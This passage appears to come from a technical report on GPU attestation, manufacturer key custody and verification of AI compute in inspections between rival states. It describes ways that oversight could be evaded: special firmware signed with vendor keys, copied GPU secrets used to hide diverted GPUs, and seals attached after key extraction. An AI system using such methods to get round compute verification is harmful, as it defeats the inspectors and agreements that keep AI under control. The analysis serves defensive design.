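Operators elsewhere are worried most immediately about delay and paperwork. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a regional hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the new US rules were "another hurdle" for honest customers who had already passed background checks. He said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped those customers get approval for GPUs.

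Confidentiality may become a bigger issue once operators have to enrol. NVIDIA could learn from utilization figures how much spare capacity a neocloud has, which would help it negotiate the price of the neocloud's next order. NVIDIA also says it will gather anonymous data on faults across all users to develop failure prediction. A neocloud's own customers have reason to ask which measurements their provider sends, since these may describe their work too.

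At the end of November 2026, Congress was still considering the Chip Security Act. The location requirement for neoclouds is therefore NVIDIA's own policy. The remote-access rule is a Commerce Department regulation, which NVIDIA wants Congress to support with a law. For now, NVIDIA decides which operators must enrol, which GPUs are covered and what happens to operators who refuse.

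## Who holds the keys: what must be believed about the manufacturer

Fleet Intelligence relies on keys that NVIDIA certified. The Commerce Department can accept this more easily than an inspector from a rival state, who has to consider what NVIDIA, or a thief or government that obtained its keys, could do with them.

### What each key lets its holder do

A manufacturer may hold four kinds of key, and each would support a different deception.

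| What someone holds | What they could make a verifier believe | Could anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of one GPU's secret | That this GPU signed a report, with any measurements they choose | Hardly, because the signature is valid. Answers from the same GPU in two places at once would be a clue |
| The key that certifies devices | That a GPU exists which nobody ever made | Yes, if the verifier has a list of the real GPUs or a reliable count of them |
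| The key that signs firmware | Nothing by itself. It lets a real GPU run altered firmware, but the measurement will be unfamiliar | Usually, from the mismatch, unless the altered firmware controls the measuring |
| The key that signs reference values | That an unapproved measurement is approved | Yes, if verifiers in different places compare their files |

The key that signs firmware and the key that signs reference values are most dangerous when one party holds both. That party could build special firmware for one cluster, sign it and issue a reference value for it. The GPUs would start this firmware, measure it correctly and pass attestation.

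NVIDIA needs the three signing keys to make and support its GPUs, but it has no obvious need for copies of the GPUs' secrets. Such copies would let someone at NVIDIA hide the removal of GPUs that an inspector had already recorded, which the certifying key alone would not. Suppose an inspector records the identity keys of a cluster's 1,000 GPUs, and the operator then moves 100 of them to a secret site with help from someone at NVIDIA. The helper could use the certifying key to create 100 new identities, but they wouldn't be on the inspector's list. If the helper also had copies of the 100 missing GPUs' secrets, an ordinary computer could answer for those GPUs, and all 1,000 identities would match.

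A copied secret also threatens the hospital's data. Someone who controls the connection and can sign as the GPU could set up one encrypted session with the hospital and another with the real GPU, and read everything that passes between them. They would have to intercept the session as it starts, because a copied signing key normally can't decrypt a session recorded earlier.

The host of an inspection is at risk too, because anyone who can sign as a GPU can forge a report that the GPU is running forbidden firmware. The host can also claim that the manufacturer forged a report when an inspector has obtained a genuine one showing forbidden firmware.

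### How a chip gets its secret

In the simplest method, factory equipment generates a random number and writes it into the chip's fuses. The number then exists outside the chip, if only briefly, and the buyer has to believe that the factory deleted it. Alternatively, the chip generates the number itself, sets its own fuses, and outputs only the matching public key for the manufacturer to certify, so nobody outside the chip needs to see the number.

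Generating secrets on the chip depends on the chip's random number generator. Suppose a sabotaged generator makes 256-bit secrets from only 32 bits of real randomness. The secrets would look random to anyone who didn't know how the generator made them, but there would be only 2³² possibilities, or about 4.3 billion. A computer that tests a million per second would find the right one within 72 minutes.

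It also matters whether a secret stays on the chip that generated it. Public information from the three main manufacturers is uneven on all of these points.

| | Intel | AMD | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the chip's secret originate? | Partly disclosed, and accounts differ | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Does the manufacturer keep a copy? | Yes for one root key, according to older documents; no for the other, according to Intel | Not disclosed, but its certificate service suggests that it can recompute keys | Not disclosed |
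| Who certifies the new key after a security update? | Intel | AMD | The GPU itself |

### What Intel keeps

Intel's processors matter to GPU customers because they sign the report on the virtual machine in many GPU servers. Each processor with SGX, Intel's technology for running isolated programs, has two root secrets in its fuses. The root provisioning key lets Intel recognise the processor as genuine. The root sealing key is the basis for most other keys, including those programs use to encrypt stored data.

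Intel says that it generates the sealing keys at random, burns them into the fuses and then removes all traces of them from its systems. This wording implies that Intel's systems held the keys at some point. *Key Derivation*, an unsigned set of notes on confidential computing, says instead that the processor generates its own sealing key during production. In either case, an outsider can't confirm that no copy remains.

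Intel seems to treat the provisioning key differently, by keeping a copy. According to heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX*, older SGX documents describe how Intel generates this key for each processor and stores it in a hardware security module, but Intel no longer publishes documentation on the key. Intel would keep the key because, according to the unsigned notes, a processor that requests a certificate includes a value derived from its provisioning key, and Intel issues the certificate only if it can derive the same value from its own copy.

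It is less clear whether Intel could use this copy to sign as the processor. According to heise online, the provisioning certification key, which Intel certifies, is derived from both root keys. If so, and if Intel really deletes the sealing key, it can recognise a processor but can't compute its certification key. If the certification key depends on the provisioning key alone, Intel can compute it.

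Intel's own guide gives a clearer answer for servers with more than one processor, which include most eight-GPU servers. Intel describes these steps:

1. When the server first starts, the processors' microcode (their lowest-level software) generates random 128-bit platform keys that all the processors share.
2. Each processor encrypts the platform keys with its own hardware key, and the server's start-up firmware stores the results in flash memory.
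3. The microcode also encrypts the platform keys for Intel's registration service. It puts them in a file called the platform manifest, which every processor signs.
4. The registration service checks the signatures against Intel's database of genuine processors.
5. The service uses the platform keys to compute the server's public certification key, and issues a certificate for it.

The customer's machine generates the platform keys, and Intel also receives them. The guide mentions only the public half of the certification key, but deriving a key pair from a secret in this way normally involves computing the private half first.

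A server's owner can register it with Intel directly or indirectly. In direct registration, Intel stores the encrypted platform keys in its database. In indirect registration, Intel uses the keys only long enough to issue the certificate, and the owner must keep the manifest for later requests. The certificate's "Cached Keys" flag shows which form the owner chose, so a verifier could reject servers whose keys Intel has stored. Once a server's keys are marked as stored, the owner can't reverse that status for those keys, but a factory reset makes the server generate new ones, which the owner can then register indirectly.

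The flag would help a hospital worried about theft from Intel's database. It does little for an inspector who distrusts Intel, because Intel sets the flag and handles the keys in both cases. The platform keys alone would not let an attacker decrypt data that an SGX program has stored, because decryption also requires another value unique to the server.

### AMD's certificates on request

AMD's server processors sign with a key that is specific to one chip running one combination of firmware versions, so each security update gives the chip a new key that AMD has to certify. According to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), a customer sends the chip's identifier and the firmware's security version numbers to AMD's server, which creates the certificate on request and doesn't store it. Customers can also get certificates for firmware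 that AMD hasn't released yet.

The request doesn't include the chip's public key, so AMD's server must get the key some other way. AMD could in theory have computed every possible public key at the factory. For Milan and Genoa, two generations of its server processors, the specification allows 128 values for each of three version numbers and 256 for a fourth:

128³ × 256 = 2²⁹ ≈ 537 million keys per chip

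At 49 bytes per compressed public key, AMD would need about 26 gigabytes per processor to store the keys in advance. Much more likely, the server computes each key on request from a secret that AMD kept. If so, AMD could also produce signatures that pass as the chip's.

The specification doesn't confirm this. There are ways to compute new elliptic-curve public keys without knowing the corresponding private keys, and AMD doesn't disclose whether it uses such a method.

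AMD also offers cloud companies a key that it supplies from outside the chip. According to AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023), the key comes from a 256-bit seed unique to one cloud company and one processor type. The company requests the key material from AMD's server and loads it into its processors. The certificate names the company instead of the chip, so a competitor can't use it to recognise individual processors and estimate the size of the fleet. But AMD must be able to compute these keys, at least when it supplies them.

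### What NVIDIA has and hasn't disclosed

NVIDIA writes that the factory fuses a private signing key into each Blackwell GPU and that the GPU never exposes this key to software, firmware or the host system. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) also describes a key fused onto the GPU. Both statements concern the finished product and leave open whether the GPU or factory equipment generated the key, and whether NVIDIA kept a copy.

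NVIDIA has less reason than Intel or AMD to keep copies of its devices' keys. After a firmware update, an H100 uses its device identity key to certify its own new attestation key, so NVIDIA doesn't have to recompute anything from a stored copy. However, NVIDIA's product terms, read literally, allow it to collect a GPU's private identity key. NVIDIA could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how it generates the keys and letting an outside auditor examine the process.

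### Why a copied secret also destroys anonymity

Direct anonymous attestation (DAA), which gives each inspector a different list of pseudonyms, works only if nobody outside a GPU knows that GPU's secret. In the earlier example, the two inspectors couldn't tell which of their pseudonyms belonged to GPU A, but someone with a copy of its secret could calculate both. Someone with copies of all the secrets could match every pseudonym on both lists to a serial number. Even for millions of GPUs, this would take an ordinary computer less than a day. DAA's joining procedure is meant to prevent this by having the device choose the secret and never show it to the issuer. But the procedure doesn't help if the device derives the secret from a fused number that the factory recorded.

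Intel used a related scheme, EPID, for SGX. Swami (2017), in *SGX Remote Attestation Is Not Sufficient*, analysed Intel's programs for obtaining EPID keys and signing with them, and reported largely positive findings. But even a sound program can't protect a device's anonymity from someone who has the device's secret. On multi-processor servers, Intel can compute the server's lasting identifier directly from the platform keys, without breaking any pseudonyms.

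### Who is willing to trust the manufacturer

Most commercial users accept the manufacturer as a trusted party. Nertney writes that a host system that has finished its start-up checks has still "implicitly trusted the hardware vendors". The hospital has good reason to do the same, because NVIDIA has no evident interest in patient records and would lose a great deal of business if someone caught it forging reports. A promise to delete keys would remove only part of the risk, since NVIDIA could also have built a hidden weakness into the GPU.

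In an essay from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Gloria Z considers agreements between rival states, where the operator may have influence over the manufacturer. Gloria Z finds key provenance (who generated the keys and who has had access to them) the hardest part to accept in that setting. Gloria Z considers most other weaknesses of hardware-isolated computing fixable with enough work, but finds no settled design for this one. Relying only on vendors from one country is also likely to be unacceptable, in Gloria Z's view. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all headquartered in Santa Clara, California.

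*Verifying International Agreements on AI* is more pessimistic about the security features of AI chips in general. It cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. A hardware-security expert interviewed for the paper said that researchers had broken the guarantees of every hardware security module they obtained. AMD runs its certificate service on such modules, and Intel reportedly stores its provisioning keys in one, so even an honest manufacturer might lose its keys to attackers.

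I expect the hospital can still rely on attestation despite all this, since its adversary is usually a dishonest cloud employee. The inspector's adversary may be a government with years to prepare, so the inspector needs either stronger guarantees about the keys or a method that doesn't depend on them.

### Keeping the secret inside the chip

If a chip generates its own secret and never exports it, buyers no longer have to believe that the factory deleted its copy. They still have to trust the random number generator and believe that no test mode can read the fuses. The manufacturer also still decides which public keys to certify.

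A physically unclonable function (PUF) avoids storing the secret. Because of tiny manufacturing variations, some memory cells tend to start as 0 and others as 1. The chip reads this pattern at each start, corrects the few cells that differ from their usual values, and turns the result into a key.

Gloria Z suggests that physical unclonable functions (PUFs) may be an exception to the rule that a key's origin must be taken on trust. I think this is too hopeful. A PUF makes it hard to build a second chip with the same pattern, but the manufacturer could read the pattern during testing and compute the key on an ordinary computer. Someone also has to confirm that a public key came from a PUF and not from a program imitating one.

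*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) identifies a GPU by timing differences in its memory system, without the manufacturer's keys. A customer can measure these differences on a consumer Blackwell card without special privileges. An inspector could measure each GPU in person and recognise it later, whatever NVIDIA had done with its keys. The inspector would still have to trust the software that reported the timings, and recognising a GPU doesn't show which firmware it is running.

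### Dividing the manufacturer's powers

Several parties could share custody of the certifying key so that none of them could use it alone. A common method, Shamir's secret sharing, hides the key in a line. Let the key be 7, choose a random slope, say 5, and keep only remainders after division by 23:

*y* = 7 + 5*x* mod 23

The manufacturer gets the point (1, 12), an American auditor gets (2, 17) and a Chinese auditor gets (3, 22). Any two points determine the line, and therefore the key, but a single point fits every possible key. In practice, the parties would use a threshold signature, which lets two of them sign together without assembling the key.

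With split custody, the inspector no longer has to trust one company with the certifying key, but does have to assume that two of the parties won't collude. Splitting that key doesn't stop anyone from copying a GPU's secret. To prevent that, two parties could each write a random number into the GPU, which would hash the two together to make its secret. Neither party could then compute the secret alone, though both would have to trust that the GPU hashed the numbers correctly and didn't leak the result.

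An owner's certificate for the GPU's existing identity key replaces only the manufacturer's certificate and doesn't protect against a copied secret. If the owner instead adds random data from which the chip derives a new identity key, as Caliptra allows, a manufacturer's copy of the original secret is not enough to sign with the new key.

This suits a hospital that owns its servers. In an inspection, however, the owner is the party under suspicion and could keep a copy of whatever it installed, so the inspector would have to install the data, or each side would have to install some.

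*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that it may be feasible to transfer the power to approve firmware from an untrusted vendor to a chosen verifier by revoking cryptographic keys. An inspector with this power would not have to worry that NVIDIA might sign a special build. But NVIDIA hasn't documented a way to do this on an H100, and the inspector would be approving firmware without being able to read its source code.

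The inspector could also sign firmware that spied on the host or refuse to sign an urgent security update. Requiring signatures from both NVIDIA and the inspector would be safer, because neither could introduce firmware alone. The inspector could still block an update, and the arrangement wouldn't affect copies of secrets already in the fuses.

### Several independent roots

A device could also have keys from more than one authority. The Intel patent *Flexible provisioning of attestation keys in secure enclaves* (Beaney, Cabre and colleagues, 2018) describes a computer that obtains one attestation key from one service and another key from a second. Intel now lets third parties build their own SGX attestation infrastructure, partly for organisations that don't want to outsource decisions about trust. Its design for multi-processor servers also allows other registration authorities, though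 a server must generate new platform keys before it can switch authorities.

These alternatives still depend partly on Intel. A different registration authority would still need Intel's certificates to tell whether the processors were genuine. Intel noted that others could implement an EPID issuer, but that its own key facility was the only one available.

Roots of trust from different manufacturers help only if they attest to the same fact. A server may contain an AMD processor, an NVIDIA GPU and a TPM from a third company, each with its own root. If someone forges the GPU's report, the other two reports can be accurate without contradicting it. To detect the forgery, the verifier would need a second device that could independently observe the GPU's firmware or behaviour, and current servers don't have one.

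### Public logs

Certificate authorities for websites already record their certificates in public logs, which anyone can search and nobody can alter without being detected. GPU certificates could be logged the same way, and verifiers would reject any that came without proof of being in the log. NVIDIA could then not pass off a nonexistent GPU as real without leaving a public record. If the log were a Merkle tree of four million certificates, each proof would need 22 hashes, or about 700 bytes.

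However, someone needs an independent count of the real GPUs to recognise an invented one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites an estimate that NVIDIA shipped nearly four million data-center GPUs in 2023. If outsiders could count these only to within 1%, 40,000 invented GPUs might go unnoticed. A log also can't reveal that a secret has been copied, because copying it doesn't create a new certificate.

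Logs would work better against firmware built for a single cluster. If every approved firmware hash and reference value had to appear in a public log, NVIDIA couldn't give one cluster its own version without showing the entry to everyone. Gloria Z recommends logging the software of AI services for the same reason. NVIDIA already lists its RIM files publicly, but a list that its publisher can edit offers weaker protection. A log wouldn't expose a hidden function in firmware that every customer receives.

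AMD would have to change its system to support a certificate log. It doesn't store the certificates it issues, and IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service* notes that the interface has no methods for enumeration.

### Open designs and chip inspection

With an open design such as Caliptra, outsiders can look for hidden functions instead of relying on the manufacturer's description. Gloria Z was once pessimistic about open chip designs but now finds them promising, partly because some are used in commercial products such as Chromebooks. Buyers still have to believe that the factory built the published design.

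Inspectors could try to check this by scanning finished chips and comparing them with their design files, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists that comparison as an open research problem. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a circuit by changing only the impurities in the silicon, which leaves the layout looking normal.

Such a scan would probably destroy the chip, so inspectors would have to take a random sample, such as the 300 out of 10,000 GPUs in the earlier example. At the paper's price of $30,000 per H100, that sample would cost $9 million, or 3% of the value of all 10,000 GPUs. A flaw in the design itself would be far more expensive, since replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion by the paper's estimate.

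Even a perfect scan can't show whether someone has a copy of the chip's secret, because copying a number doesn't alter the chip. An auditor in the factory might notice equipment that recorded secrets. But as Gloria Z points out, everyone else would then have to trust the auditor.

### Verification without mutually trusted chips

Two rival states may not need a chip that both of them trust. Each could rely on its own equipment and check the other's by watching what goes in and out. A check on a cluster's network traffic might work like this:

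1. Optical splitters copy the light in the fibres that connect the servers to the outside. Splitters contain no computing parts, so both sides can take samples apart and understand them.
2. The inspector's device hashes the copied traffic and sends only the hashes out of the building. The host gets a copy of this output and repeats the calculation, to confirm that the device sent nothing else.
3. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes at random, and the host brings the original data into a closed room on the site.
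4. Computers from each side examine the data and repeat part of the work. The two sides compare the results, and only an agreed answer, such as pass or fail, leaves the room.

This doesn't depend on NVIDIA's keys. Even with a copy of every GPU's secret, NVIDIA couldn't change the hashes the inspector had already received.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a similar division of control for a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that analyses the host's data. The verifier supplies and operates the computers. The host, or someone it trusts, controls the surrounding room, blocks radio signals and checks what people carry out. The paper also proposes network taps with simple, open designs. Both sides could scan the taps and take apart a random sample. Operators could add some of these devices to existing clusters, whereas better security inside the GPU would require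 new chips.

Such checks test whether the declared work explains the traffic, but unlike attestation, they don't establish which firmware a GPU started. Data that stays inside a server never reaches the splitter, and an operator might smuggle other data past it by radio or through the power lines. The inspector would still need to look for undeclared data centers.

Repeating the work is hard because GPUs can give slightly different results when they add the same numbers in a different order. The host would have to record enough detail, such as how many requests the GPU processed together, for the inspector's computers to reproduce the result exactly.

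*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists suitable network taps and the analysis of their data as unsolved problems. If engineers solve them, an inspector could use taps alongside attestation. An operator with copies of its GPUs' secrets would then have to forge attestation reports and also produce network traffic consistent with them.

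## What to do when a key, a firmware version or a signature scheme fails

A verifier may accept a sound report and later have reason to doubt it. Someone may extract a GPU's key, find a flaw in firmware that NVIDIA approved, or discover an attack that weakens the signature scheme. The verifier then has to decide which old reports it can still trust and how to get reliable new ones. NVIDIA will help with some of these failures but has said that it is not responsible for others.

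### Attacks that the manufacturers exclude

Gu and colleagues describe the threat model for NVIDIA's design, in which the attacker may control the server's operating system and start-up firmware, alter the traffic between CPU and GPU, load other firmware onto the GPU board, and unplug the GPU. The model excludes the sophisticated physical attacks mentioned earlier. It also excludes denial of service, because whoever runs the server can always switch it off.

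These exclusions matter little to the hospital. A dishonest employee of the cloud company would need unusual skills and time alone with the hardware, and an outage would interrupt the hospital's work without exposing its records. The exclusions matter more to the inspector, because the party under suspicion owns the machines and can take them to its own laboratory. It can also switch GPUs off, blame a fault and leave a gap in the record.

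CPU makers exclude physical attacks from their threat models too. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, researchers with physical access have extracted attestation keys from Intel and AMD processors, which also weakened the checks on attached NVIDIA GPUs. A GPU's own signature is as reliable as before, but the verifier may no longer know which software requested the report.

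Intel (2025) responded that its memory encryption was never meant to stop such attacks and that it would not issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. For one of the attacks, it recommended a stronger memory-protection mode available on newer server processors. Intel's later *TEE.fail* (2025) covers an attack on those newer processors, and Intel still treats such attacks as out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also announces no fix. A policy that rejects only machines with listed vulnerabilities or outdated firmware may therefore still accept machines open to these attacks.

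Manufacturers sometimes fix flaws outside their threat models. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that requires physical access, but AMD released updates for it anyway. It also lists a bit in the platform information that corresponds to the fix, and a verifier could require that bit.

Intel advises relying parties to find out how well the owner protects the machines, and notes that owners can identify the platform certificates they hold. A cloud company could give the hospital a list of certificates for the servers in its guarded buildings. If a criminal extracted a key from a second-hand server at home, that server's certificate would not be on the list. An inspector would gain much less from such a list, because the suspect would supply it.

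### A leaked device key

A verifier that learns of a leaked GPU key should reject that GPU's `ueid` in its own policy at once, then report the leak to NVIDIA. NVIDIA can put the certificate on hold while it investigates and revoke it later. Other verifiers will detect the hold or revocation through their usual status checks.

Suppose someone extracts a key on 1 March, a whistleblower reveals it on 20 May, and NVIDIA revokes the certificate on 27 May. A verifier that stores status answers for a day might accept the key until 28 May, giving the thief 88 days to use it. With hourly checks, 88 × 24 = 2,112 reports from that GPU are in doubt. Storing answers adds only one day to that period, while rejecting the GPU on 20 May would have shortened it by eight.

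The verifier will rarely know when the key was stolen, so it should doubt every report since it last had independent evidence that the chip was intact, such as an unbroken seal at an inspection. If there was no inspection, it should doubt every report since the day the operator received the GPU.

Nobody can reset the fuses, and a new certificate for the same key wouldn't help because the thief still has the key. The operator has to replace the GPU, at least for any use that depends on attestation. Intel's multi-processor servers, by contrast, generate new platform keys after a factory reset, but an operator that extracted the old keys can probably extract the new ones the same way.

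If the provisioner key, which certifies individual GPUs, leaked, NVIDIA would have to revoke the provisioner's certificate. Every GPU certified under it would then fail attestation, although the GPUs' own keys would not be compromised. NVIDIA would need to certify those keys again and deliver the new certificates. In the meantime, an inspector who had recorded the GPUs' identity keys in person could still recognise the GPUs.

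Anonymity makes recovery harder. Under direct anonymous attestation (DAA), NVIDIA can't revoke a GPU's signatures while the secret stolen from that GPU stays private. If the GPUs signed with random bases, any anonymous report could have come from the thief, so all the anonymous reports are in doubt.

Verifiers should keep old DAA signatures so that if a stolen secret surfaces a year later, they can still find the signatures made with it. If the secret never surfaces, the issuer can retire its signing key and ask all the GPUs to join again. For 10,000 GPUs, that means another 400 batches of joins to exclude a single thief, and it works only if the thief lacks the permanent key that a GPU uses to join.

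### A flaw in approved firmware

Operators can usually repair flawed firmware by installing a corrected version. The verifier has to make sure they have done so, because the old version still matches its own reference values.

Manufacturers sometimes publish the minimum security version to check for after fixing a flaw. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes a flaw that could let an administrator interfere with an isolated virtual machine. The advisory gives a minimum of 0x1D (29 in decimal) for EPYC 7003 processors and 0x1C (28) for the EPYC 8004 series. A verifier that applied the same minimum to every processor would either accept some vulnerable ones or reject some repaired ones.

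NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* similarly gives a minimum VBIOS for each Hopper model that runs in single-GPU confidential computing mode.

| GPU | Minimum VBIOS | Would 96.00.9F.00.01 be new enough? |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 96.00.D9.00.XX | No |
| H20 | 96.00.D0.00.06 | No |
| H800 | 96.00.5E.00.02 | Yes, by number alone |

The last column shows the version on the hospital's four H100s in the earlier example. The parts appear to be hexadecimal numbers, so 9F is 159 and D9 is 217. GPU-0, the sound one, would match its reference values and still fall below this minimum. NVIDIA's figures are the versions the mode needs with this software release, so a newer version could still have a security flaw. A relying party should also watch NVIDIA's security notices.

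It helps to announce a new minimum firmware version before enforcing it. If an inspector raised the minimum overnight, all 10,000 GPUs in a cluster might fail attestation, and any that failed for a worse reason would be hard to spot. The inspector could instead set a deadline and list the GPUs that still have the old version. Even after the deadline, some failures will be innocent, such as those caused by memory repairs that older drivers don't recognise.

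Unlike a minimum version requirement, which applies only when someone checks, rollback protection also works between checks. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain that the device compares the firmware's version number with a value in secure memory and refuses to run firmware that is too old. If an update raises the lowest permitted version from 7 to 8, version 7 won't start again, even though NVIDIA's signature on it is still valid. The operator therefore can't go back to version 7 if version 8 turns out to be unreliable. Petrie and Aarne also warn that secure boot doesn't fully resist physical attacks, so an operator with a well-equipped laboratory might get around both protections.

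An update can also replace a stolen attestation key, since a changed firmware measurement can produce a new one. In the earlier toy example, the approved firmware gave private key 4. If the corrected firmware's hash byte were 30, the new private key would be 11 × 30 mod 96 = 42. With a real one-way function, someone who had stolen the old key couldn't work out the new one.

But the thief can keep signing with the old key, whose certificate is still valid, and can forge a report with the new version number. A policy that checks only the reported version would accept the forgery. The thief can't change the firmware identifier in the certificate, though, because the GPU's identity key signed the certificate. The verifier should therefore reject any attestation certificate with the flawed firmware's identifier, whatever version the report gives.

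A firmware update replaces an exposed attestation key only if it changes firmware from which the key is derived. An update to a later stage may leave the key unchanged. If the flaw exposed the fused secret or the identity key, no update can help, and the verifier should treat the GPU's device key as leaked.

### A weakened signature scheme

According to NVIDIA's documentation, the attestation keys of its network cards use the elliptic curve P-384. Nobody knows a practical way to compute a private key from its public key on such a curve with ordinary computers, but a large quantum computer could do it. Such a computer would weaken hashes much less, so a verifier could still use the measurements but would no longer know who had signed them.

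A broken signature scheme would be a far broader failure than a leaked key, because the attacker wouldn't need any hardware. Every certificate contains a public key, so anyone who had collected GPU certificates could compute the GPUs' private keys. Someone who did the same with the manufacturer's root key could forge whole chains of certificates. Revocation couldn't repair this if the revocation responses were signed with the same scheme.

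The identity key in an existing GPU can't be replaced with one of another type, because the factory set it in fuses. New firmware could perhaps generate a post-quantum key, one for a scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and the old identity key could certify it, as it already certifies each new attestation key. The GPU would have to do this before P-384 is broken. After that, a forger could produce the same certificate, so someone would have to certify the new key in person. The read-only code that checks the first piece of firmware can't change either. NVIDIA doesn't seem to have published an upgrade path for the H100.

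The message protocol is less of an obstacle to adopting post-quantum signatures. SPDM 1.4 supports post-quantum algorithms, although NVIDIA documents only version 1.1 for its network cards, and a new protocol doesn't change a key stored in fuses. Intel (2026) advertises post-quantum-ready authentication of microcode in its client and server chips. This protects the code that a processor loads, but the processor may not sign its attestation reports with a post-quantum key.

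The issue became more urgent in December 2026, when the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in current use (NSA, 2026). It warned that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be hard to update, and that devices bought without quantum-resistant protection could need costly replacement. A day later, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, but he wouldn't name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers (Martin, 2026).

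The public doesn't know whether P-384 is affected. US and British officials say there is no immediate threat, at least not a widespread one, and a verifier has no reason to reject its P-384 reports today, though it has reason to ask vendors for their plans. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) reports that the NSA has advised organisations to set up post-quantum certificate authorities and roots of trust, and to identify which systems they can't upgrade. Keenan Skelly of Divergent Labs told gHale that nobody had broken RSA, but that owners would have to replace devices whose cryptography was set at the factory.

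The replacement schemes are also open to doubt. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that research by the AI company Anthropic weakened the mathematical basis of ML-DSA, one of the new signature standards, without breaking it in practice. A cautious buyer could ask for chips that sign each report with both P-384 and a post-quantum scheme, so that a forger would have to break both.

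Otto also reports that new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. The White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) sets the end of 2030 as the date for federal agencies generally to remove as much quantum risk as feasible. AI chips may take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a hardware change takes 1–4 years to reach all the leading designs, and that older chips then remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7–3.9 years. If chipmakers started in January 2027, chips with the old keys would stop being useful for frontier AI between about September 2030 and the end of 2034.

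If the inspector and the host each store a hash of this year's reports now, neither can later pass off a forgery as one of them, even if P-384 has failed by then. Hashes don't protect confidentiality, though. Someone who recorded the hospital's encrypted traffic might be able to decrypt it years later if the method that set up the session keys also failed. The hospital should therefore ask about post-quantum key exchange first, because its patient records will still be sensitive in 2040.

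### Seals, inspections and cameras

Someone who extracts a key may leave the GPU working normally, with the same measurements and valid signatures. An inspector needs physical evidence to detect the extraction.

Petrie and Aarne consider it enough for the proposed enclosure around the AI chip to be tamper-evident if the inspector only wants to verify past use. Nobody should be able to open many of these enclosures without leaving traces. Guarantees about future use require more, because an inspector who finds a broken seal months later can't undo what the operator has already done. For these guarantees, the enclosure should permanently disable the chip before an attacker can extract its keys or get around the rules.

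Automatic disabling makes false alarms expensive. Suppose each GPU's enclosure has a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm in a year. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs would lose about 10 a year, worth $300,000 at $30,000 each. If the enclosures were only tamper-evident, each false alarm would require an inspection instead. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that developers would tolerate a 1–2% cost increase in ordinary circumstances, or $300–600 per GPU at that price.

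It may be possible to fit enclosures to existing GPUs, but a seal can't show what happened before someone attached it. An operator that extracted a GPU's key last year could seal the GPU today and pass every later inspection. The safest place to attach a seal is therefore the factory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists the design and manufacture of tamper-proof server enclosures as an open task, and warns that insecure AI chips may need replacing.

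Inspectors can start with simpler measures, such as putting numbered seals on the servers, photographing them, and checking a random sample at each visit. Cameras could record the racks between visits, and the inspector could compare the footage with the attestation log. If a GPU stopped responding for six hours and the footage shows someone removing its server, the inspector should examine that GPU. If the camera recorded nothing during those six hours, the inspector should examine every GPU in its view. The host will want the cameras to face the racks and away from screens and keyboards. Both sides will also need a procedure for repairs, since GPUs fail often enough that someone will have to open the servers.

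### Which reports to doubt

| Event | Past reports in doubt | What to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU's identity key or fused secret leaks | All reports from that GPU since the last evidence that it was intact | Reject the GPU, look for its identity in two places at once, and check its replacement |
| A CPU's attestation key leaks | That server's CPU reports, and any GPU reports that relied on them to identify the software | Who had physical access, and whether other servers in the same place are intact |
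| The provisioner key leaks | Reports from any GPU whose identity nobody had recorded independently | Compare all identities with production records or an inspector's list |
| An anonymous GPU's secret leaks | With a fixed basename, one entry per inspection; with random bases, every anonymous report | Test stored signatures if the secret is known; otherwise have all the GPUs join again |
| Approved firmware has a flaw, but no key leaked | Reports with the affected version, as evidence of what the GPU did after it started | Update, raise the minimum version, and request a report with a new nonce |
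| A firmware flaw exposes the attestation key | All reports under certificates with that firmware's identifier, even if they give a newer version | Update, reject the old identifier, and confirm that the attestation key has changed |
| NVIDIA revokes a reference file's certificate | Passes that relied on that file | Find out why, change versions if necessary, and repeat the comparison |
| Measurements change after a memory repair | None, if a supported driver accepts the repaired GPU | Update the driver and repeat the check |
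| The signature scheme fails | Reports from after the earliest plausible date of the break, and older ones without a hash from before it | Move to new keys, and certify them in person if the old scheme has already failed |
| A seal is broken, or camera footage is missing | Reports from the affected GPUs since the last good inspection | Open the servers, check the GPUs' identities, and replace any GPU that shows signs of tampering |
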